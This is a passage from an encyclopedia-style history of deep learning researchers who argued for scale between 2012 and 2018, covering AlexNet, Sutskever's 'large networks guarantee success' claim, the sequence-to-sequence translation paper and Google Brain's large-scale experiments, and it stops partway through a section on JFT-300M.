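# Deep learning researchers who argued for scale before GPT-2, 2012 to 2018

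## What researchers meant by scale, and the claims they made for it

Deep learning is a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program called a neural network learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. After 2012 it became the standard method for recognising images and speech, and today's chatbots use it. Between 2012 and 2018, some researchers argued in papers, talks and internal memos that the main way to make neural networks more capable was to make them larger and train them on more data with more computing power. "Scale" usually means network size, data and computing power, together or individually. These researchers did not all mean the same thing by scale, and some made much stronger claims for it than others.

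### Neural networks and how researchers train them

A neural network is a large formula made of many copies of one simple part, the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. With three inputs a₁, a₂ and a₃, it computes x = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ and outputs f(x). The most common f in this period was max(0, x), which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero.

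Neurons sit in layers. The first layer receives raw data, such as the colour values of an image's pixels, and each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it. The last layer gives the answer, such as a score for each kind of animal. A "deep" network has many layers. In a review of the field for *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote that the layers of an image network typically come to detect edges, then arrangements of edges, then parts of objects, then whole objects. The network learns these detectors during training, without an engineer designing them.

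The weights are the network's parameters, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Training sets them by gradient descent. The weights start out random. The training program runs a small batch of examples through the network and computes a single number, the loss, which measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. It then works out, for every weight, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together form the gradient, and each weight moves a small step against its own slope:

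new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a slope of 0.5 and a step size of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.005. The program repeats this with batch after batch until the loss stops falling. By the 1980s, researchers had worked out backpropagation, an efficient way to compute all the slopes. But most machine learning researchers had dropped neural networks by the late 1990s, partly because many people expected gradient descent to get stuck at poor settings of the weights. LeCun and colleagues reported that this rarely happens with large networks, which nearly always end up at solutions of similar quality.

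In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as a photograph with the label "leopard". Labeling takes human effort, and each label carries little information, at most about ten bits when there are a thousand categories. Unsupervised learning uses data without labels. For example, a network can learn to predict the next word in text from the internet, where the text itself contains the right answers. Much of the later debate over scale was about whether unsupervised training could work as well as training on labels.

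A network that does well on its training examples may only have memorised them. Researchers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on those. The error that matters in practice is the error on examples the network has not trained on, called generalization error. The gap between training error and generalization error tends to widen when a network has many parameters and few training examples, a problem known as overfitting. Overfitting was a standard reason to doubt that bigger networks would be better.

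The last quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It depends on the size of the network, the number of examples and the number of passes through them. A common unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second for one day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### AlexNet and the years it opened

An image recognition contest in 2012 gave these ideas a wide audience. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its annual contest gave entrants roughly 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. A system's answer counted as an error if the right label was not among its five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network now called AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had eight layers of weights,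 650,000 neurons and 60 million parameters. Training took five to six days on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games that perform many operations in parallel. OpenAI, the AI laboratory that Sutskever helped to found, later estimated that the training used less than 0.006 petaflop/s-days of computation.

In the official ImageNet 2012 results, the Toronto team had an error of 15.3% and the runner-up 26.2%. The next two teams were within a percentage point of the runner-up, and all three used image features designed by hand. The Toronto team got its winning result by averaging the outputs of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Using only the contest's own data, the team had an error of 16.4%. One network alone had an error of about 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

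The Toronto researchers had some direct evidence of how much of this was due to scale. A version with half as many filters in most of its image-processing layers did 1.2 percentage points worse, although it had roughly as many parameters. A network that trained first on the 15 million images and then on the contest data had an error rate of 16.6% instead of 18.2%, but it also had an extra layer, so the improvement can't all be attributed to more data. From results like these, they concluded that they could do better "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". They had also written "More data = good" in slides for a talk given before the paper appeared (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012).

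But AlexNet's success also depended on its design and training methods. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image and so needs far fewer parameters than a fully connected network. A smaller test network learned six times faster with the activation function max(0, x) than with an older one. Overfitting was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images, so the team added shifted and mirrored copies of the images and used "dropout", which randomly switches off half of the neurons in some layers during training. Without these methods, the larger network would have been too slow to train or would have overfitted badly. Most successes that people later credited to scale also depended on a similar combination of size and methods.

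The period ends naturally on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described it as a "direct scale-up" of its predecessor, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, 25 times as many as AlexNet, and was trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It set records on several tests of language modelling. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree without any training for those tasks, although it remained far behind specialised systems. OpenAI expected further gains from more compute and data. GPT-2 gave those who argued for scale in language a public demonstration to point to, where previously they had to extrapolate from images, speech, games and much smaller language models.

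### Four claims of increasing strength

Several different claims about scale are easy to confuse. The differences are clearer in a hypothetical example, in which a laboratory trains a network to name birds from recordings of their song.

The weakest claim is the improvement claim, that more data, larger models or more compute improve results on a given task. The laboratory makes this claim when it predicts that twice as many recordings will mean fewer mistakes, without predicting how many fewer. A single experiment can test the claim.

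According to the predictability claim, the improvement also follows a regular curve, which researchers can measure and extrapolate. Suppose the network misidentifies 32% of new recordings after training on 1,000, 16% after 10,000 and 8% after 100,000. Every tenfold increase in data has halved the error, so the laboratory forecasts 4% for a million recordings. This relation is a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. The error, as a fraction, is about 2.56 × D^(−0.3), where D is the number of recordings, and it forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The forecast can be tested, and it would be wrong if the error at a million recordings turned out to be 7%.

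Then the laboratory announces that a big enough network of the present design, with enough labelled recordings, will identify any sound that a trained listener can identify in a second. This is a task sufficiency claim, meaning a claim that enough scale, with known methods, solves a whole class of tasks. The curve does not establish this, because the error might level off before it is low enough to be useful, or the data might not exist. At the rate above, getting from 4% to 0.5% would take a billion recordings. Such a claim is also hard to refute unless the person making it says beforehand how much scale is enough, since a defender can always reply that the failed network was too small.

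Finally, the director of the laboratory predicts that the same recipe, with enough text, pictures and sound, will produce a machine that can do most people's jobs, including the director's. This is the general sufficiency claim, which holds that scale, with few new ideas, leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. No experiment possible between 2012 and 2018 would have settled it. Researchers could also disagree about whether a given change was a new idea or an engineering detail.

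Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) makes a similar distinction near the top of this range. Its "strong" hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge, which is close to general sufficiency. The essay attributes a "weak" version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In this version, AGI needs the right algorithms, which people must find piece by piece, though each piece improves with scale. The position is coherent, but it is an outsider's reading of DeepMind, not the laboratory's own statement.

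Many people have accepted the first claim, that larger networks do better, but rejected the last, that some size will be enough. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the best-known figures in deep learning, expected many more successes because the method needs little engineering by hand and so can easily take advantage of more computation and data. But they concluded that major progress in AI will come from systems that combine this kind of learning with complex reasoning, and that "new paradigms are needed" for it. They were more explicit in *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021). They wrote that simply scaling systems up often improves them dramatically, and cited the better text of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. They also listed deficiencies that they thought scaling alone could not overcome: current systems needed far more examples than people do, coped badly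 when conditions differed from those in training, and had barely started on tasks that take deliberate, step-by-step thought.

### Records of the time and later recollection

Evidence of who believed which claim, and when, comes from what people wrote or said on record at the time and from what they recalled years later. The two kinds deserve different weight. The AlexNet paper contains both in its 2017 reprint, to which the magazine *Communications of the ACM* added a prologue and epilogue.

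The 2012 paper makes the improvement claim and stays close to the experiments. The three researchers reported that their results had improved as they made the network larger and trained it longer, and that they were still many orders of magnitude short of the human visual system. They also expected unsupervised training to help, though they had not used it. The 2017 prologue makes a stronger claim, much nearer to task sufficiency, about complicated tasks that combine many noisy cues: "With enough computation and enough data, learning beats programming". The three may well have believed this in 2012, but the earlier text does not show that they did. The epilogue gives later evidence on the original claim. By 2015 the error had fallen by a further factor of three, which the epilogue credits to better hardware, more layers and "a host of technical advances".

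Recollections are also less reliable when the person remembering has built a career or a company on the idea. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes Sutskever recalling that the ideas behind deep learning already existed, but that the field lacked data, compute and "conviction" that the combination would work. This explanation is plausible, and Sutskever was in a position to know. But by the time of the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the host introduced him as cofounder and chief scientist of OpenAI, a company with a great deal at stake in that conviction. Interviewers seldom ask people who were equally convinced of something that failed. Later accounts can still explain someone's reasons or reveal a private document, but they are weak evidence of how confident that person was, or when.

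Slides from the time may leave out qualifications that the speaker made aloud, and the date on a file shows only that the words existed by then. For instance, University of Toronto course slides from Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) include the words *Success is the only possible outcome*, which resemble Sutskever's claim that success is guaranteed. Guerzhoy and Zhang credit the slides to Sutskever but do not say when he first used them.

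## Ilya Sutskever's claim that large networks guarantee success, 2013 to 2015

The claim in those slides has two parts. The first is that a large network of about ten layers can, given the right weights, perform any task that a person performs in a tenth of a second. The second is that gradient descent will find those weights, or ones nearly as good, given enough labelled examples. Sutskever argued for both parts in talks, a research paper, an essay and interviews while he worked at Google between 2013 and 2015. Together the two parts make a task sufficiency claim, and Sutskever gave reasons for it that other people could check.

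### Ten steps in a tenth of a second

The first part goes by the name of the deep learning hypothesis, the title of one of the slides. It starts from the speed of the brain:

1. A neuron in the brain fires at most about 100 times a second, or once every 0.01 seconds.
2. A person can recognise an object in about 0.1 seconds.
3. In that time a neuron can fire at most 0.1 × 100 = 10 times, so the brain has time for about ten steps in a row. Each step can be very large, since huge numbers of neurons work at once.
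4. A layer of an artificial network is also a single step in which many neurons work at once.
5. So a network with ten layers, if the layers are large enough, has room for the same computation.

In the version Guerzhoy and Zhang adapted for their course, the conclusion is that "a big 10-layer neural network" can match people at any task they finish in 0.1 seconds.

In an interview with Beyer (2015), in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, Sutskever called this an old argument and recalled a paper on it from the early 1980s. That was probably *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982) by Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, or work that followed it. Feldman and Ballard reasoned that neurons take a few milliseconds to respond and people do complex things in a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain must do them in fewer than a hundred steps. Supporters of this "hundred-step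 argument" used it against theories in which the mind runs through thousands of instructions one after another, as an ordinary computer program does. Sutskever used it to estimate how deep a network has to be.

The two estimates differ by a factor of ten, which shows how rough they are. Sutskever based his count on how often one neuron can fire, but the length of a chain depends on how soon one neuron can set off the next, which may take less than 0.01 seconds. The figure of ten also happened to match the number of layers researchers could train. In a January 2015 essay, Sutskever said that by large deep networks he meant networks of 10 to 20 layers, "because this is what can be trained with today's algorithms". Later in the essay, he proposed a 50-layer network for recognising objects.

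Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, shared this confidence. *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a post on the data science blog Gradient Flow, reported on public talks that Dean and Sutskever gave in the same week. Both expected large ten-layer networks, given enough training data, to match people at any perception task that takes 0.1 seconds. They also admitted that the excitement about deep learning rested on experimental results, and that little theory explained why eight to ten layers worked well. The post is undated, but it describes Sutskever as a Google employee, so the talks took place in 2013 or later.

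In the essay, Sutskever also addressed the objection that a network with enough steps might still need an impossible number of neurons. He argued that the brain sets an upper limit, because it does the same tasks with a large but finite number of neurons. He then extended his claim from ordinary people to experts, writing that if even one person in the world can do a very complex task in a fraction of a second, a large network with the right weights could do it too.

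The comparison with the brain is the argument's weak point. Sutskever conceded that his conclusion was "not scientific fact", because real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones, though he added that they might be much less powerful. If imitating one real neuron took a small network of five layers, ten firings would require 50 layers, which nobody could train reliably in 2013. The argument would still hold in a weaker form, but it would require a deeper network.

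The brain also has feedback connections, which run from later areas back to earlier ones, and an ordinary layered network has none. This matters less for a task that takes a tenth of a second, because an engineer can unroll a loop that runs ten times into ten layers by using more neurons. It matters much more when a person thinks for a minute or an hour, because the same neurons then take part thousands of times. The hypothesis covers recognising a face or a spoken word, but not longer tasks such as planning a journey or proving a theorem.

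### Translation as a test

The introduction to *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) contains the boldest version of the claim's second part, about training. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le wrote that if a large network has a good setting of its parameters for a task, for example because people do the task very rapidly, "supervised backpropagation will find these parameters and solve the problem". Their one condition was that the labelled training set must hold enough information to specify the parameters.

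The paper itself was about translating English into French. Ordinary networks take inputs of a fixed size, and sentences vary in length. The three researchers therefore used two LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read or write one word at a time and carry a memory from each word to the next. The first LSTM read the English sentence and turned it into a list of 8,000 numbers. The second started from that list, v, and wrote the French sentence word by word, using at each point the words already written:

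p(French sentence | English sentence) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the French words. Training adjusted the weights to make the correct translations as probable as possible. The model trained on 12 million sentence pairs containing 348 million French words and 304 million English ones. Each LSTM had four layers, and the whole model had 384 million parameters, more than six times as many as AlexNet. Training took about ten days on a machine with eight GPUs.

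The team compared its LSTMs with a phrase-based system, the standard technology of the time, which assembled translations from a large table of phrase pairs. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. The phrase-based system scored 33.30. A single LSTM scored lower, at 30.59, but five LSTMs combined scored 34.81. The best system on this test scored 37.0.

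Size helped, since each added layer cut the model's uncertainty about the next word by nearly 10%. But one of the largest gains came from reversing the order of the English input words, which raised a single LSTM's translation score from 26.17 to 30.59 without enlarging the network. The reversal put the first English words close to the first French words, which made the link between them easier to learn, though Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation for the size of the effect.

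The first submitted version of *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* scored only 16.2, according to the peer reviews on NeurIPS's page for the paper. In their reply to the reviewers, the researchers explained that they had mistakenly used less than a quarter of the training data. After they corrected this, doubled the vocabulary and trained on smaller batches, six LSTMs together scored 30.77. Because they made all three changes at once, the improvement can't be credited to data alone. One reviewer had doubted that the idea could ever be practical, arguing that a solution must work on long sentences and this one clearly could not. In the final paper, translation quality did not fall for sentences of up to 35 words and fell only slightly for the longest.

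The translation experiment was good evidence that large networks could do more than recognise images. It was weaker evidence for the deep learning hypothesis, because people take longer than a tenth of a second to translate a long sentence, and the LSTM itself takes dozens of steps. In Simonite's short profile, *Ilya Sutskever, 29*, Sutskever explained that slow neurons imply few steps, then said that "the same philosophy" had worked for translation, without arguing that the reasoning about neurons applied there.

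Sutskever presented the paper at the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in December 2014. His closing slide stated the claim in its best-known form, that a large dataset and a very big network guarantee success. According to the later course slides, the network, the set of labelled examples and the GPU budget must all be big enough, but they give no figures. The examples had to be labelled because the guarantee covered only supervised learning. Sutskever seems to have repeated the message often. In a talk transcribed by VoiceTube, a fellow researcher said that Sutskever, then still at Google, "keeps saying, bigger is better".

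### Power and training in the 2015 essay

A month after the talk, Sutskever wrote out the full argument in *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, a guest post on the blog of Yisong Yue, a machine learning professor at Caltech. He dated one of its remarks 8 January 2015, and another blogger recommended the post that March in *Ilya Sutskever's reveals net training secrets on Ysong Yue's blog!* (2015), so it dates from this period. The post is more careful than the slide. Sutskever expected a large, deep network with a good dataset to "probably" solve a hard problem, or at least come close. He also admitted that nobody could tell in advance whether a deep network would solve a given problem.

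Sutskever argued that a model must be both powerful, meaning that some setting of its parameters solves the problem, and trainable, meaning that a learning algorithm can find such a setting. Depth makes a model powerful because each layer is one step of a computation, so more layers allow longer algorithms. As an example, he said that a modestly sized network with only two hidden layers (layers between input and output) can sort N numbers of N bits each. This surprised him so much that he trained a small network to sort ten 6-bit numbers, and found it easy to do.

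Older methods could also solve any problem in principle. The nearest neighbour method stores its training examples and answers with the label of the most similar one. It would never be wrong if it stored every possible input, but there are far too many to store. Sutskever argued that deep networks can solve many problems at a practical size.

There is much less theory about trainability. Finding the best weights is intractable in the worst case, even for some networks with three hidden neurons. Yet gradient descent does well on the tasks people care about, and Sutskever called this the "main pillar of deep learning". He believed networks learn the most obvious correlations first and use them to learn more complicated ones.

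He tested this idea on parity, the problem of telling whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. No single bit or weighted sum of the bits correlates with the answer, so training has no easy starting point. He trained networks to solve parity for 25 and 29 bits, but never succeeded with 31.

The failure shows the gap between the two conditions, because a small network with 31 hidden neurons can compute 31-bit parity. The first neuron fires if at least one input is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on up to 31. The output adds the odd-numbered neurons and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when the number of 1s is odd and 0 when it is even. This network has about a thousand parameters, and an engineer can write them all down. Sutskever said only that he had not succeeded, and he wondered whether larger starting weights would have helped. Researchers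 later trained a differently designed network to compute parity for 250 bits.

Images and speech are full of the easy correlations that parity lacks, which is probably why the claim held up so well for them. But a person's ability to do a task quickly doesn't show that examples of the task contain such correlations. The brain may have evolved its solution, or learned it in a way that gradient descent does not imitate.

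Training also took skill, and a laboratory with plenty of data and GPUs could still fail without it. The essay has 13 points of practical advice, from preparing the data to choosing the step size, and Sutskever particularly stressed the choice of random initial weights. He wrote that researchers had for years started with weights that were too small and had wrongly concluded that gradient descent could not train deep networks from random weights. In the talk that Gradient Flow reported, he spoke of an "oral tradition" of tricks that are hard to learn from papers.

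### How many examples are enough

The most testable part of the essay is Sutskever's estimate of how large a dataset should be. He started from a theorem he credited to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. If a learner chooses among a finite number of functions, F, then training error will be close to test error for all of them once the number of training cases exceeds log F by a small constant factor. A computer typically stores each parameter in 32 bits, so a network with N parameters has at most 2^(32N) possible settings, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is 32N. Sutskever concluded that a network will not overfit much with more than 32N training cases. If only 4 bits of each parameter matter and the rest are noise, a small multiple of 4N is enough.

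The parity network above has about a thousand parameters, so 32N is about 33,000 examples. The speakers in the Gradient Flow report used a looser rule of about one training case per parameter. The table applies all three versions to AlexNet and to the translation model, counting every French word as a training case.

| Cases per parameter | AlexNet needs | Translation model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 million | 384 million |
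| 4 | 240 million | 1.5 billion |
| 32 | 1.9 billion | 12.3 billion |
| Cases it had | 1.2 million images | 348 million French words |

The translation model roughly meets the loosest version. AlexNet, the method's most famous success, misses all three, by factors of 50, 200 and 1,600. It also fails the translation paper's condition that the labels hold enough information to specify the parameters. At ten bits or less per label, its 1.2 million labels carry at most about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter.

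The Toronto team added shifted and mirrored copies of its images, which multiplied their number by 2,048, to about 2.5 billion. That is more than 32N, but the copies do not close this gap, because the theorem requires independent examples and the 2,048 versions of each photograph are nearly identical.

The rule is also weaker as a guarantee than it looks. In a standard form of the theorem, and leaving out a small term for the chance of an unlucky sample, the gap between training and test error with m cases is at most

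√(ln F / 2m)

With F = 2^(32N) and m = 32N, this comes to 0.59. The two errors are then guaranteed to be within 59 percentage points of each other, which is too wide a range to be useful. Reducing the limit to 10 points requires about 1,100 cases per parameter. Real networks have far smaller gaps between the two errors with far less data, so the theorem can't explain why they generalize.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading deep learning researcher at the University of Montreal who doubted more generally that scale was enough, raised a related objection in the comments below the essay. He wrote that Sutskever's reasons would apply just as well to kernel machines, an older method that makes predictions by comparing a new case with stored examples. Bengio thought that deep networks could also generalize to cases far from their training examples, because their design includes the assumption that separate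 factors produce the data and that a network can learn about each factor on its own.

His example was photographs of people, who differ in gender, age, hair colour and whether they wear glasses. A network can learn to detect glasses without having seen them with every combination of the other traits. Twenty yes-or-no traits give about a million combinations, but a deep network needs only 20 detectors. A standard kernel machine may need examples of a large share of the combinations.

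Sutskever replied that a kernel machine of reasonable size is not powerful, because it can't carry out a many-step computation such as sorting or multiplication. By generalization he meant only a small gap between training and test error. He thought this was easy to get with more training cases than parameters, and that the hard part was making the training error low. He called the fit between deep networks and the problems people want to solve "a very nontrivial fact about the universe", and said he could only speculate about the reason for it. Bengio answered that Sutskever's idea of power already included the helpful assumption. Sutskever then said he basically agreed with everything, though he doubted that independent factors were the full explanation.

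The exchange ended politely, but AlexNet supports Bengio's side. The network had 50 times more parameters than training images and still did well on new photographs, which comparing those two numbers cannot explain. The design of the network, the training method or the images must also have helped. The practical advice to build a bigger network and collect more data did not depend on the explanation.

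### What Sutskever left out, and how his views changed

In 2015 Sutskever was confident about large networks only when they were trained on labelled data. He wrote in the essay that unsupervised learning was "completely mysterious and incomprehensible" to him. That August he told Beyer that he could not even say what researchers wanted from it, and that it had not yet made a profound difference to any important application. He was sure that people learn this way, since a child in class sees few worked examples with answers, and he expected an explosion of new applications once researchers understood it.

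He was much surer about supervised learning, and said he had been since before AlexNet. While working with James Martens on a method for training deep networks, he had concluded that with a very large network and a lot of data "you will almost necessarily succeed". He said this belief led him to work with Krizhevsky on image recognition. By 2015 he thought "everybody knows" to collect a lot of data and train a big network.

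The most striking later successes of scale, GPT-2 and its successors, came from training without labels, which he had found mysterious. The second LSTM in the translation system was already similar to these models. As the 2014 paper noted, it was a language model that also took an English sentence into account. But his 2014 guarantee did not cover models trained without labels, and the essay did not predict what they would learn.

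Sutskever qualified his claims about scale more as those models grew. In Stanford eCorner's clip *The Future of Deep Learning* (April 2023), he credited scaling with much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-3 but expected things to "change a little bit". In December 2024 he returned to NeurIPS to accept an award for the translation paper and predicted that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever predicts major shift in AI development*, 2024). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He reasoned that computing power keeps growing, but there is only so much text on the internet.

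Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. By then he was running Safe Superintelligence, a company he had co-founded, which was betting on new ideas and so had an interest in this view.

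Sutskever now thought the most fundamental problem was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Ten years earlier he had told Bengio that generalization was the easy part. He now used the word more as Bengio had, to mean how well a system handles what its training did not cover. He also returned to the old weak point about neurons and conceded that human neurons may "do more compute than we think".

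But he still reasoned from the brain. People learn quickly and reliably even in mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them for. Sutskever took this as proof that there is a better principle of learning that machines could use. As with parity, the argument is that a solution exists, not that anyone will find it soon. He acknowledged the role of faith in such work, saying that a belief about how things must be "sustains you when the experiments contradict you", since the fault may be a bug in the program. The same belief can also keep a researcher on a wrong path, and he offered no rule for telling the two cases apart.

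Many people took the interview to mean that scaling was over. Sutskever corrected this within days, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He wrote that current methods would keep improving but that something important would still be missing. His long-term expectations remain high. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ex-OpenAI chief scientist and SSI co-founder*, featured his prediction that AI will one day do "all the things that we can do".

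In the interview, Sutskever estimated that a system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people was 5 to 20 years away, which means about 2030 to 2045. His interviewer, Patel, now expects faster progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He expects this because he thinks AI will take over AI research. If it does, AI systems may find whatever Sutskever thinks is missing, so the early arrival of such AI would not show that scale alone had been enough.

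## Google's work on bigger models and more data, 2012 to 2018

Sutskever made his boldest claims at Google Brain, a research group that Jeff Dean helped to found in 2011. Its working rule was the more modest improvement claim, that a bigger network with more data and computing power does better on a given task. Google could test this rule at sizes that few others could afford. Most of the large experiments its researchers published up to 2017 supported it, but in two tests the largest network did worse than a smaller one.

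### Dean's slide and chart

In early 2016, Dean showed a slide in *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems* that listed what improves the results of neural networks: "more data + bigger models + more computation". He added in brackets that better algorithms, new insights and improved techniques "always help, too!" He showed the same slide a few months later in *Large-Scale Deep Learning With TensorFlow*, a talk on Google's free software for building neural networks.

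The three items on the slide depend on each other. According to a written account of the first talk, High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a network that gets more data but stays the same size eventually uses up its capacity on obvious facts. A bigger network can also learn subtle patterns that occur in only a tiny fraction of examples. But training a network ten times as large on ten times as much data takes roughly a hundred times as much computation.

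With the line in brackets, the slide does not amount to a claim that scale is enough, but Dean still gave scale most of the credit for recent progress. According to the slides for the TensorFlow talk, many of the successful techniques were 20 to 30 years old, and what had changed was the supply of computing power and large datasets.

Dean made the same argument in 2017 with a chart in *Scaling Machine Learning with TensorFlow*. It plots accuracy against scale, meaning data size and model size, with one curve for neural networks and another for all other approaches. At the small scale of the 1980s and 1990s, the other approaches are more accurate. More compute moves the comparison to a larger scale, where neural networks are more accurate. The last version of the chart, for the future, moves the comparison to an even larger scale.

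The chart suggests that most researchers had dropped neural networks by the late 1990s because they had compared methods at a scale where neural networks do worse than the alternatives. But it is a sketch with no numbers on its axes, so readers can't tell at what scale the curves cross or how steeply they rise. Only the version for the future makes a prediction, and it gives the direction of change without the amount.

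The idea was several years older than these talks. In June 2012, Dean and Ng wrote in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I* that most networks so far had only 1 to 10 million connections, and that they "suspected" much larger ones would be significantly more accurate. Andrew Ng was then a Stanford professor working part-time at Google. Much later, in Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*, Dean recalled that the network they were describing had cemented the group's belief in scaling.

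### Training one network on a thousand machines

The network Dean and Ng wanted was too large for one machine to train in a reasonable time, so Google built DistBelief, which Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) described in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*. It divides the work in two ways. In model parallelism, each machine holds one part of the network, for example the neurons that look at one region of an image, and the machines exchange only the signals that cross between parts. In data parallelism, several complete copies of the network train at once on different portions of the data. Each copy fetches the current weights from a central store, computes a gradient on a small batch of examples and sends it to the store, which updates the weights. The copies do not wait for one another, so they often use slightly outdated weights. Dean and colleagues admitted that there was little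 theory to show this was safe, but it worked remarkably well in practice.

Extra machines sped up large networks more than small ones. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran fastest on eight machines, but only 2.2 times as fast as on one. Image networks with up to 1.7 billion parameters sped up more.

### The network that learned to detect cats

The best-known product of DistBelief is the network that Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) described in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* and presented at a conference in June 2012. They wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabeled images, so they trained one on a single frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had nine layers and a billion parameters, about a hundred times as many parameters as most large networks of the time.

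The network was an autoencoder, which turns an image into features and then tries to rebuild the image from them. The loss was the error in the rebuilt image plus a penalty for having many features active at once, which pushed the network to describe each image with a few informative features. Five copies of the network trained in parallel, each spread over 169 machines. The cluster had 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total, and training took three days.

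Afterwards, Le and colleagues searched the network for the single neuron that best separated faces from other images. The best neuron classified 81.7% of 37,000 test images correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". Choosing the best of many neurons explains little of this improvement, because the best neuron before training reached only 67%. When the team removed frames with faces from the training data, accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the network had learned its detector from the faces in the videos. Another neuron detected cats with 74.8% accuracy, which is the result the press and public remembered.

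The team then added labels and trained the network to sort ImageNet pictures into categories, with these results:

| Test | Earlier best | Large network, labels only | Large network, unlabelled training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 22,000 categories | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

Dean and Ng's announcement reported a 70% relative improvement on 22,000 categories and credited it to unlabelled data. This was only partly right, since the middle column shows that about two-thirds of the gain came from the large network trained on labels alone. On the test with 10,000 categories, however, the network beat the previous best result only when it was also trained on unlabelled data.

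There was little evidence that size itself mattered. The best neuron in a one-layer network reached only 71% on faces, which shows that depth helped. But when Le and colleagues varied the number of feature maps (sets of neurons that process the same image in parallel), accuracy changed only slightly. AlexNet, which came later that year, was far smaller and used only labelled images.

### A cheaper copy and a larger one

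A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary graphics cards in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (2013). The team, which included Ng, came from Stanford and the chip maker Nvidia. Their main obstacle was moving data between machines. A GPU could compute a gradient for 250 million parameters in milliseconds, but sending it to another machine over a standard network took at least eight seconds. They solved this by using much faster network hardware and by splitting each image, along with the neurons that process it, across the GPUs.

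Three machines with four GPUs each trained a network of 1.8 billion parameters in a couple of days. The network's best neuron for detecting faces was right 88.2% of the time on a similar test. The Register (2013) put the cost of Google's equipment at around $1 million and the GPU system at around $20,000.

The team then used 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion parameters on the same 10 million images. It did worse than the previous network, with the accuracy of the best neuron falling from 88.2% to 86.5% for faces, from 80.2% to 74.5% for upper bodies and from 73.0% to 69.4% for cats. Adjusting the settings helped a little, and Coates and colleagues suggested that networks of this size might need new algorithms.

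This result shows that adding parameters can fail, but it is consistent with Dean's slide, where he asked for more data as well as a bigger model. One likely reason for the failure is that the training goal did not match the test. The team found that training all the layers of a network together lowered the loss but produced no better detectors. If a lower loss does not help with the task, a larger network that reaches a lower loss won't help either. Researchers remained interested in size anyway. In *Large-Scale Deep Learning on the YFCC100M Dataset* (2015), Ni, Pearce and colleagues scaled a similar design to more than 15 billion parameters on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

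### Three hundred million labelled images

Image recognition networks grew deeper every year after AlexNet, but in 2017 researchers were still training them on the same million or so ImageNet pictures. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) examined the effect of training on 300 times as many. The four researchers worked at Google Research, and two of them were also at Carnegie Mellon University. Google's Image Understanding and Expander teams had built the dataset, so Google Brain does not deserve sole credit for the work.

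The dataset, JFT-300M, had 300 million images in 18,291 categories. An algorithm had labelled the images using signals from the web and from users, and about 20% of the labels were wrong. The team trained a 101-layer network to predict these labels, then trained it further on other tasks, including COCO, a standard test of finding and naming the objects in a picture. COCO scores run from 0 to 100, and a system loses points for missed objects, false detections and badly placed outlines.

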